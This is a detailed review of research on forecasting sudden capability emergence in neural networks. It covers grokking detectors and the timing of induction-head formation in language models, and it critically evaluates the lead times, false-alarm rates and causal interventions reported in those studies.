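The test uses two batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from the current weights, it takes one gradient step on A and then one on B. It then goes back and takes them in the opposite order. If the slopes do not change from place to place, both routes end at the same point. If the landscape curves, the end points generally differ. Xu calls the normalised gap the commutator defect:

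D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two endpoints, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches.

Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97. The models grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², but never a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Xu set the onset at the point where D exceeded both ten times its early value and an absolute threshold of 20. In all 12 grokking runs at the standard learning rate, the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. The mean lead was 1,117 steps, roughly two fifths of the wait for that accuracy.

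Xu then varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Slower training produced longer leads, following

lead time ∝ (time to grokking)^1.27

so a run that takes twice as long has about 2.4 times the lead. At the slowest rate, grokking took about 136,000 steps and the lead was about 128,000, or 95 per cent of the run. An exponent above 1 cannot hold indefinitely, since the lead would eventually exceed the run itself. The fit also covers only runs with a detectable onset. Four operations grokked at all six learning rates, with three seeds each, which makes 72 runs, but only 43 are in the fit.

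Xu describes the growing lead as a widening predictive window. But the same alarm preceded grokking by about 1,100 steps at one learning rate and 128,000 at another, so without earlier runs under the same settings, it would be little help in predicting when grokking will occur.

The defect would not reliably predict whether grokking will happen either. In the two operations that never grokked, it still rose to 30–50 times its early value. It rose to more than 500 times that value in every run that grokked, but the two groups overlapped early on, when a warning would have been useful. When Xu switched off weight decay for operations that normally grok, the defect showed a comparable rise, but the networks did not generalise.

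Another of Xu's measures better separated the runs that grokked from those that didn't. It is the gap between the second and third strongest patterns of movement across ten consecutive weight updates. This gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average. It shrank in only one of 12 matched runs without weight decay. However, weight decay is also what makes grokking possible in this comparison, so the shrinkage may partly reflect weight decay itself.

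### Blocking and boosting the change

Xu also intervened during training. Xu first examined a completed run and extracted the few directions along which the attention layers' weights had mostly moved. Xu then trained again, keeping the gradient along 16 such directions and shrinking the rest, the "orthogonal gradient flow", by a chosen fraction. Shrinking it by 75 per cent delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps. Removing it entirely prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

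Complete removal is weak evidence about curvature. As Xu acknowledges, confining training to 16 random directions out of 290,000 also prevented grokking, because almost nothing can be learned in so small a space. The argument therefore depends on the partial reductions, where the random version had little effect. But shrinking everything outside 16 random directions shrinks nearly the whole gradient evenly, and Xu's optimiser, AdamW, would largely undo that because it adjusts its steps for the gradient's overall size. This alone may explain why the random control had little effect.

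The opposite intervention gave a clearer result. Xu repeatedly pushed the weights in the direction of the commutator, by 50 to 500 times the size of an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs grokked at about the usual time, around step 3,200, so adding curvature-related movement did not make the networks generalise earlier.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, repeated the experiments on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. One large push along the commutator direction brought grokking on the Dyck task forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, but the same kind of push stopped SCAN networks from grokking within the training budget. With milder noise, SCAN networks grokked at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500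 in three ordinary runs. Suppressing the orthogonal gradient delayed or prevented generalisation on both tasks.

The defect also rose before grokking on these tasks, with exponents of 1.18 and 1.13, but its timing was a poor predictor of when an individual run would grok. Two SCAN runs with the same settings and different seeds both crossed the threshold at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. On the bracket task, one run crossed the threshold at step 1,000 and grokked at step 44,000, while another with the same settings crossed at step 13,500 and grokked at step 29,000.

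SCAN and Dyck are still small, closed tasks. Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments differ from language-model pretraining in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. They add that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results from these experiments carry over to pretraining.

### Class separation in the last hidden layer

Curvature describes the surroundings of the weights. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looked instead at how the network arranges its examples internally. ILDR, the inter/intra-class distance ratio, uses the activations just before the output layer and treats every possible answer as a class:

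ILDR = (average squared distance between class centres) / (average squared distance of examples from their own class centre)

The ratio is low when the network scatters sums with the same answer across the space, and it rises as the network groups them and moves sums with different answers apart. The formula uses up to 1,500 held-out examples, so memorising the training set cannot inflate the ratio.

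Golwala tried thresholds on one separate seed, set the alarm at 2.5 times the value at step 3,000, and then kept it fixed. In all eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came before test accuracy reached 95 per cent. The lead was 950 ± 250 steps, or 9 to 24 per cent of the wait. It was 2,900 steps in a single run on division and 14,800 in a single run on S₅, where grokking took 20,200 steps.

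These leads probably overstate the warning somewhat, because they run until accuracy reaches 95 per cent and so include any time it spent climbing. ILDR also requires the right answers to held-out examples, and anyone who has those can calculate held-out loss or the probability the network gives to each right answer. Golwala's eight-seed study compares ILDR with the total size of the weights and a running average of the gradient, but not with a continuous score on the same held-out examples. The results therefore do not establish that looking inside the network gave an earlier warning than its outputs could have given. All eight runs grokked, so the study does not measure how often ILDR gives false alarms.

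Whether the weights shrink before or after grokking seems to depend on the task and on how large a drop counts as an onset. On modular multiplication, the weights shrank past Golwala's threshold about 450 steps after grokking, and Golwala concludes that the shrinkage is a consequence of generalisation. On S₅, they passed the threshold 12,600 steps before grokking. In Nanda's network, the weights also shrank throughout circuit formation.

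### A warning computed from outputs

Some progress may be detectable without examining a network's internals. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, recorded the log-probability that a transformer gave to the right answer on 100 fixed training examples. They summarised these values at each step by 19 quantiles, which preserve differences between examples that an average would hide. Within each stretch of training, they fitted a linear rule for how the quantiles change. Their measure is the residual, the part of the change that the rule does not reproduce.

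A high residual means that a simple continuing trend does not describe how the network's confidence is changing. When the residual was high, small random changes to the weights disturbed the network about three times as much as when it was low.

Wang and colleagues reported both lead time and false alarms for an alarm that went off when the residual stayed above ten times its baseline for two consecutive windows. Of 17 runs on new seeds, five grokked. The alarm came before grokking in four of those five, with a median lead of 1,068 steps (95 per cent confidence interval 142 to 2,426). It also went off in six of the 12 runs that did not grok. Grokking therefore followed 40 per cent of the alarms, compared with a base rate of 29 per cent across all runs.

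A threshold half as high caught all five grokking runs but raised false alarms in 11 of the other 12. On an earlier set of seeds, the chosen rule produced almost no alarms and identified none of the grokking runs. Wang and colleagues present the residual as a way to find periods that deserve closer inspection, and they explicitly do not claim that it is a universal predictor.

They also applied the same procedure to the network's hidden activations, and it raised no alarm in any of four grokking runs. They attribute this to their method, which works better when each example yields a single number rather than a long list. Still, in this experiment the outputs gave more warning than the internals. Ranking 22 runs by the total size of their weights, a much simpler internal quantity, placed grokking runs above non-grokking ones 98 per cent of the time. Ranking them by the maximum residual did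 so only 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The weight ranking uses the whole run, so it can help distinguish the two kinds of run but not predict when the change will come.

### Forecasts scored on 466 runs

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested such signals more strictly before applying the approach to language models. The grokking half of the paper uses 466 training runs of transformers on modular arithmetic and simple networks classifying MNIST handwritten digits. In some runs, interventions such as holding the size of the weights fixed changed the time to generalisation by a factor of up to about 100. A forecaster could raise one alarm per run, using only data from the run up to that point. Howe chose the alarm thresholds on one set of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5 per cent of those that never generalised, and scored them on other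 runs.

On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, 60 per cent of the delay, on held-out seeds. Howe then publicly registered predictions before starting a new set of runs. The median lead in those runs was 18,000 steps, well above the registered minimum of 5,200.

The forecaster failed when the training recipe changed. When Howe fitted it only to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, the lead vanished, as it did for a forecaster based on weight size alone. In ordinary runs, weight size is a good indicator of whether a network is ready to generalise, and the combined forecaster had used it to avoid false alarms. But the interventions held the weights at sizes where ordinary runs never generalise, and the networks generalised anyway, so relying on weight size made the combined forecaster fail.

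A plain probe of what the network's representations contained still gave early warning after the change, with leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms in sets of runs where failures resembled successes. Howe got the best result under changed conditions by combining the probe with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier research on the mechanism rather than fitted to the data. This combination kept a lead of 12,400 steps. Thresholds fitted on digits did not work on arithmetic, or vice versa.

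For modular arithmetic, no forecaster stayed within the 5 per cent limit on false alarms. Nanda and colleagues had followed the internal progress of networks that did grok, but Howe's collection also included networks that had acquired much of the relevant internal structure and could not generalise. These networks showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before their transition.

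The longest lead in the project, 34,200 steps in the initial validation, came from a spectral measure. It needed no labels, which would have made it useful for detecting a capability that nobody had defined in advance. Howe registered a confirmation test on fresh runs, and the measure failed because it gave alarms on networks that never generalised. Howe then checked individual runs and found that the measure had been responding largely to the interventions themselves.

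## In-context learning: the order in which the circuit forms

Language models, unlike grokking networks, see most of their training text only once, but they also acquire in-context learning suddenly. This capability, the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes next, improves sharply early in training, in the same period that a circuit of attention heads in two different layers appears. The finished circuit improves the model's predictions as soon as it works, so any internal change that precedes the capability must be in the circuit's parts. Some of these parts form before the whole circuit does anything useful.

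### From A B … A to B

Suppose a text mentions "The Dursleys" and later reaches "The Durs". The model splits the name into two tokens, "Durs" and "leys". If the name was not in the training data, the model has to get "leys" from the earlier mention. In general, the text has the pattern A B … A, and the model has to predict B.

A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. When token B follows token A, the head records in the residual stream at B's position that A came before it. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend to B and raise B's logit. This works for any A and B, so the model can use it on names and sequences it has never seen.

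In a standard transformer, the circuit needs two layers of attention. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current position's contents with those of other positions. In the first layer, B's position holds no information about its neighbour, so no head there can search for "the token that followed A". An induction head can do this only if it reads from the part of the stream where the previous-token head writes. Researchers call this link between heads composition.

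Three scores make it possible to date the steps.

- The *previous-token score* is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token immediately before the current one, averaged over random sequences.
- The *prefix-matching score* uses a random sequence that repeats. When a token comes up for the second time, the score is the share of the head's attention on whatever followed it the first time. Because the tokens are random, phrases memorised in training are no help.
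- The *in-context-learning score* is the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra text.

The two attention scores are task-specific measures, and the in-context-learning score is a behavioural metric.

### Circuit and capability in the same window

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning developed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for the large models was perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through. In the small models trained for the study, it developed between 1 and 3 billion tokens.

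Before the change, the loss was less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token than on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, and the gap stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, compared with 1.16 times for a gap of 0.15.

The change also produced a visible bump in the overall training loss, which averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely affect it. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". An induction head would cause this mistake, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

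Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window as in-context learning, so the lead time of the complete circuit is about zero. This is unsurprising, because a head that finds the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and raises that token's logit, immediately lowers the loss on repeated text, which affects the in-context-learning score.

Olsson and colleagues could not have detected a short lead in the larger models because they saved snapshots at doubling intervals. One snapshot was at 2.15 billion tokens and the next was at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. They acknowledge that a coincidence in time is weaker evidence with only about 15 snapshots. The small models had 200 each, about one every 50 million tokens.

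### Evidence that induction heads drive the change

To test whether the circuit causes the improvement, Olsson and colleagues made it easier to build. Attention heads compare a query from the current position with a key from each position they might attend to. In the modified "smeared key" models, each head could learn to mix a position's key with the key of the position before:

k_j → σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_(j−1)

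Here k_j is the key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts separately for each head. The mixture lets B's key contain information about A without a previous-token head. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should acquire it, and deeper ones might acquire it sooner. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the abrupt change, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual.

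The team also removed attention heads one at a time from the small models. In models without multilayer perceptrons, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. In models with multilayer perceptrons, these ablations were only suggestive, because removing a head also disturbs whatever the perceptrons do with its output. The team did not run ablations on the large models.

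Olsson and colleagues themselves raise an alternative explanation for those models. The window might be when a model learns to combine its layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. The smeared-key result shows that a one-layer model can improve without combining attention layers, so induction alone is enough for a large gain, but it does not show that induction accounts for most of the gain in a model with dozens of layers and thousands of heads.

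### Earlier steps in a two-layer language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked more closely at the steps before the window. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no multilayer perceptrons. They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how many ways the weights can vary near their current values without raising the loss (a higher value means fewer ways). They set the stage boundaries where the coefficient briefly leveled off, then checked what else had changed in each stage.

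| Training steps | Inside the model | In its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | No attention change reported | Predictions come to match how often one token follows another |
| 900–6,500 | Position information comes into use; the circuit's future heads begin to compose | Common three- and four-token sequences improve |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen | No separate change reported |
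| 8,500–17,000 | Previous-token heads strengthen further; induction heads form | In-context learning improves |

The earliest sign of the circuit is composition, which Hoogland and colleagues measured from the weights alone:

‖M W‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖)

The matrix W determines what the first-layer head writes to the stream, a second-layer head uses the matrix M to compare positions, and the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when the second head is sensitive to the directions in which the first one writes. The score began to rise between steps 900 and 6,500 for the heads that later formed the circuit. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit's foundations are in place before "any measurable change in model outputs or attention patterns".

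This claim is too strong as worded, because in the same stage the model learned common short sequences and some first-layer heads began to pay more attention to the previous token. The claim holds better for the attention patterns and outputs specific to induction, since prefix matching and in-context learning came later.

The length of the lead is uncertain because the stages are wide. Assuming in-context learning begins at step 8,500, composition leads by 7,600 steps if it starts at step 900, but by only 2,000 if it starts at step 6,500. Those leads are 89 and 24 per cent of the training steps before in-context learning begins. The previous-token heads strengthen from step 6,500, so they also lead by about 2,000 steps. These figures are distances between stage boundaries, not between onsets that the researchers defined for each score. The structural measurements come from one training run,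 but the learning coefficient showed the same first four stages in all five runs with different seeds.

An observer would also have had trouble knowing which scores to watch, since Hoogland and colleagues picked out the relevant pairs of heads by their final roles. The future induction heads' composition with other first-layer heads fell only in later stages, which suggests that the right pairs stood out less clearly at the start. Composition also shows only that one head can read what another writes, not what the two will eventually compute.

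Later researchers have sometimes overstated this result. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, writes that Hoogland and colleagues found that transitions in the learning coefficient "precede" changes in behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues themselves claim that the stages "coincide" with changes in structure and behaviour. The coefficient could help researchers find changes nobody has thought to look for, but here they used it to set the boundaries between stages. The evidence that something happens early comes from the composition scores.

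### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Previous-token heads form first, but this does not show that their formation determines when in-context learning emerges. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by giving networks parts of the circuit ready-made.

Their two-layer transformers received two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a third character that matched one of the two. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the networks could not memorise them. The networks first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, and accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for some time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

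The researchers then retrained the network with some of its activations clamped, meaning held throughout training at the values a working circuit would produce. The rest of the network learned as usual. These experiments used only one second-layer head.

| Part supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Still a sudden drop, with a similar profile |
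| The whole previous-token step, attending and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Everything needed to find the right label | A smooth decline with no plateau |
| Everything needed to copy the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the query to it, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work focused on finding the right label and tended to treat copying it as easy.

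The plateau occurs because the parts multiply. If three quantities a, b and c have to reach 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)², the push on a is (1 − abc)bc. When all three start at 0.1, this push is about 0.01. When b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, it is 0.9, about ninety times stronger. Each part therefore develops slowly while the others are missing. Multiplication also produced the long plateau in the idealised parity network.

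Previous-token attention is therefore a weak sign that in-context learning is close. A network can attend perfectly to previous tokens with most of the training needed for in-context learning still ahead, because the matching and copying parts are undeveloped. Which part causes the delay depends on the data. Adding character classes made matching take longer to learn but not copying, while adding labels made copying much harder without slowing matching. Forecasting when induction heads will appear would require knowing which part is slow to develop.

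These experiments tested dependence directly because they intervened during training. Ablating heads in the finished eight-head network was less informative, since the heads compensated for one another. Removing any second-layer head except the strongest had almost no effect, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, although that head could reach 98 per cent on its own.

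### Several circuits in turn

In the tasks so far, the answer appears in the prompt and the model only has to copy it. Many other prompts require the model to infer a task and apply it. For example, a prompt may list several countries with their capitals and end with a new country.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, built a small version of this problem. They had three tasks, each of which gave the same set of items different labels. A prompt contained four labelled items from one task, followed by a fifth item that was not among them. A two-layer transformer with a single attention head in each layer learned in three jumps:

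- It first ignored the examples and relied on labels stored in its weights. With three possible tasks, this gave 30 to 40 per cent accuracy.
- Next it used the labels in the prompt, without regard to which items they belonged to, and reached about 75 per cent.
- Finally the first layer joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head would, and the second layer used these pairs to work out the task. Accuracy reached 100 per cent.

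A model can use the labels alone to rule out a wrong answer. Suppose there are two tasks and K items, and each item has a different label within a task. The fifth item then has two possible labels, one for each task. If one of them appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other must be the answer. This happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise the model has to guess between the two, so its expected accuracy is 79 per cent with 8 items and 56 per cent with 32. Networks restricted to this circuit matched these accuracies almost exactly.

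Minegishi and colleagues measured each circuit by its attention pattern, and these measures shifted at the same training steps as accuracy. Complete circuits therefore again did not form before accuracy changed. Joining items to labels, the operation most like that of a previous-token head, did not appear noticeably earlier either. The order that Hoogland and colleagues saw in a language model may not be general.

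With two heads per layer, accuracy rose fairly smoothly instead of in jumps, and the heads specialised in different circuits. But the attention patterns showed the labels-only circuit appearing abruptly around step 30,000. Minegishi and colleagues call this hidden circuit emergence. They suggest that large language models may go through similar internal changes while their loss falls smoothly.

The accuracy curve does not show this internal change, but accuracy was already improving, so the change was not a precursor. A better output test might also have revealed it. In the one-head network, the team shuffled the labels among the examples in each prompt and found that accuracy on these prompts rose when the labels-only circuit formed.

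### Function vector heads and few-shot learning

In-context learning has two common meanings. Most people use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The evidence for induction heads mostly concerns the other meaning, which Olsson and colleagues measured as how much the loss falls as a text gets longer.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find the function vector heads, they gave a model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples. A head scored highly if this helped the model recover the right answer.

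They tested 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, but some of those heads also scored fairly highly as function vector heads. When they kept the top function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered few-shot accuracy considerably. On Olsson and colleagues' loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with scale.

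If a capability is defined by the test that measures it, the fall in loss and few-shot learning are two capabilities, and the trained models depend on different heads for each. The evidence still supports the claim that induction heads contribute to the fall in loss, but not the broader claim that they are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in large trained models.

The timing complicates this further. In the Pythia models, a family of language models with public checkpoints, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually. The function vector heads, which matter most for few-shot learning at the end of training, therefore have a negative lead, since they formed some 15,000 steps after accuracy began to rise. These dates are approximate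 because Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints per model.

Induction heads may still have started the process. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads first behaved like induction heads and then changed, and they found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction gives a model its initial few-shot ability and that the more effective function vector mechanism later takes over. Olsson and colleagues had allowed for something like this, writing that their argument was more solid for the abrupt change than for the end of training.

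Yin and Steinhardt propose testing their suggestion by removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of function vector heads. However, some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so induction cannot be a necessary first stage for every one of them.

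## How far ahead the arrival of in-context learning can be told

In some language models, previous-token heads form before induction heads, so an observer might use them to forecast when in-context learning will arrive. To be useful, that forecast has to be better than one made without examining the network. This is hard to achieve for induction heads, because the observer can already estimate roughly when they will form from two numbers chosen before training.

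### A forecast from two training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences per update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). They fitted three straight lines to each model's curve of prefix-matching scores and took the first bend as the onset of induction heads. From 29 of their own models and six Pythia models, they derived an equation for the number of updates before this onset:

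U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size and C the context size. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the numerator is about 574,000 and the two factors in the denominator are about 2.79 and 73.5, so U is about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, which puts the onset at about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size would cut the number of updates by 23 per cent, but the model would process 55 per cent more text before the onset. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

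The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the equation's accuracy, because a token count is the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update, and the tokens per update are known exactly in advance. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the equation explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation in the number of updates.

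They also trained six configurations with three random seeds each, which makes it possible to check the equation case by case.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed (average of three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

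The predictions are within about 40 per cent of the observed values, and half of them are much closer. Some of the error may come from the observations, since the team saved checkpoints only every 100 million tokens after the first 100 million.

Aoyama and colleagues also tested recall directly by counting how often a model's top prediction was B after the pattern A B … A. In the run they show, accuracy on this test began to improve slightly later than the head-level scores. But the average rank of the correct token, which also reflects improvements too small to change the top prediction, improved at about the same time as those scores.

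For B = 16 and C = 1,024, their separate equations for these measures put the onset of recall at about 3,400 updates when it is scored by rank and 9,200 when it is scored by accuracy. Most of the induction heads' apparent lead over recall therefore comes from using accuracy. With rank, the lead is 600 updates, which is about the interval between two saved checkpoints at that stage of training.

### What the equation leaves out

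The equation predicts when induction heads form, provided that the training text gives the model a reason to form them. To find out what text does, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text. They controlled how often an earlier token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that did not was close to

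reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The same token has to follow a recurring token about 37 per cent of the time if recurring tokens fill 10 per cent of positions, but only 16 per cent of the time if they fill 90 per cent. In natural text, changing the share of passages with repeated pairs affected how steeply the prefix-matching score rose but did not significantly affect when the rise began.

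*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traced induction heads back to individual training examples, reports that the most influential examples were spread evenly over training, even though the induction score rose abruptly. The heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples in the window where the rise normally happens. Induction heads seem to need a certain amount of training on suitable text more than they need any particular passage, which helps to explain why two settings can predict when they form.

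The effect of context size is less settled. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of updates by 35 per cent, but it cut them by only 11 per cent in the three-seed runs. A longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from, but it also gives each head more places to search. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the harder search eventually outweighs the benefits. If so, the equation would fail for long contexts.

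Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found the opposite relationship in a setting simple enough for proofs. Their two-layer network had to find the label of one item in a list of item–label pairs. The time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the list roughly quadrupled the time. In this task, a longer list mainly adds distractors. They also proved that when only the three parameters that make up the induction head are trained, these parameters always emerge in the same order. This supports looking for precursors, although the proof concerns a much simplified transformer whose weights all start at zero.

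The starting weights also affect when induction heads form. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compared an ordinary model with models that started from the weights of a network already trained on English or on sequences of parts of speech. Induction heads formed earlier in the models with pretrained weights, and the ordinary model caught up between about 15 and 30 million words. A prediction based only on batch size and context size cannot account for this difference.

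The equation also has no term for the learning rate, which may explain why its prediction for OLMo, a family of open language models, was far too early. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because they expected induction heads to have formed before its first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the one-billion-parameter model trained on batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. For these settings the equation gives about 300 updates, or 1.3 billion tokens. But Howe found that a first-generation OLMo model could still barely copy at 8 billion tokens and passed the threshold for copying only at 12 billion.

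Howe's threshold comes later than the first bend in a prefix-matching curve, so the two dates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still large. Groeneveld and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over at least the first 2,000 updates, so at update 300 it was no more than 15 per cent of its peak. A model learning this slowly would probably form induction heads late.

### Previous-token heads in public checkpoints

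Howe measured copying by how much better a model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears in the prompt. Howe counted the capability as present when this improvement reached 2 nats (the natural-log units usually used for language-model loss). At that threshold, the model typically gives the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability on the second occurrence. Howe counted the precursor as present when at least one early-layer head reached a previous-token score of 0.10.

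| Model family | Last checkpoint before the capability | Previous-token score there | Copying there (nats) | First checkpoint with the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo-1 | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

In Pythia, the induction score was also near zero (0.019) at 1.07 billion tokens. By the next checkpoint it had reached 0.93, and copying had jumped to 9.7 nats. The precursor came first in all three families, which differ in architecture, data and tokenisers.

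These checkpoints show that the precursor came before the capability, but they leave the length of the gap uncertain. OLMo-2 had the precursor at 1 billion tokens and could have learned to copy at any point between then and 21 billion tokens.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a lead look longer than it was. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked how many dimensions each attention head's output used, a kind of effective rank. In the head that became the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens. The head's attention passed the threshold for induction at 6.3 billion tokens, which Xu describes as a roughly twelvefold lead, but that series has no checkpoints between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate check of the noise level, Xu found a head far above the same threshold at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens.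 If it was the same head, the lead was at most fourfold.

An observer would not have known what the extra dimensions were for, because the measure also rises in heads that later perform other functions. The observer also could not rely on a fixed list of heads, because Xu found that the first induction heads to form and the final ones overlapped by only about a third in each of three models. Howe avoided this problem by using the highest score among all eligible heads.

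The number of heads required can even reverse the order in which induction heads and previous-token heads appear to form. In the OLMo model that Xu examined, three heads passed the induction threshold by 23 billion tokens, but it took until 117 billion for thirty heads to attend strongly to the previous token. An induction circuit needs only one previous-token head, so Howe's criterion fits the mechanism better.

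The Pythia models that Howe examined had the same batch and context sizes, and all of them learned to copy by the same checkpoint, so they can't be used to test whether an earlier precursor means an earlier capability. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, have since trained models from nine more seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters. But their early checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, which could easily be too far apart to detect differences between seeds.

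### Thirty runs with the same settings

To measure such differences, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different random seeds. The training text came from an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and some passages recur. The distance between repeats varied, so a network could not succeed by copying from a fixed number of positions back. An equation based on batch and context size would predict that in-context learning arrives at the same time in all 30 networks.

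The networks learned to copy between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor appeared 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training it took to learn to copy. Networks that formed the precursor sooner also learned to copy sooner. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean the networks reached both stages in exactly the same order.

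A threshold on the training loss gave the same correlation of 0.977 when Howe chose the best threshold with hindsight. But the loss crossed that threshold a median of only 50 steps before the capability appeared, and in the worst case 25 steps after. The threshold ranked the networks well because it detected the change as it was happening. A high correlation alone is therefore not evidence of useful warning, and the lead time is needed too.

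Howe also found that the timing of the small improvement in copying before the jump had almost no relation to the timing of the capability (a correlation of −0.03). This comparison is more informative than those in most of the grokking studies because it compares the internal signal with two continuous measures of the network's outputs. The outputs changed a little before the jump, but only the internal signal was both early and informative about when the jump would come.

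The precursor adds less for someone who has seen earlier runs, because they could have guessed step 6,525 for every network and never missed by more than 875 steps. Even so, it narrowed the forecast. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step window, and in-context learning arrived within that window in all 15 remaining runs. The same window, fixed in advance, was also correct for 19 of 20 new runs. Ten of the new runs used a wider network and sparser repetition, and ten used a different artificial language.

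### Why the lead is a proportion of the wait

Howe then changed how fast the networks learned, and the fixed lead of 975 steps no longer held. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The proportion was much steadier. Across 80 runs, whose times to the capability differed by a factor of up to three, the warning signal appeared at a median of 0.843 of the time to the capability. The lowest value was 0.739 and the highest 0.898. This gives a simple rule:

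t(capability) ≈ 1.19 × t(precursor)

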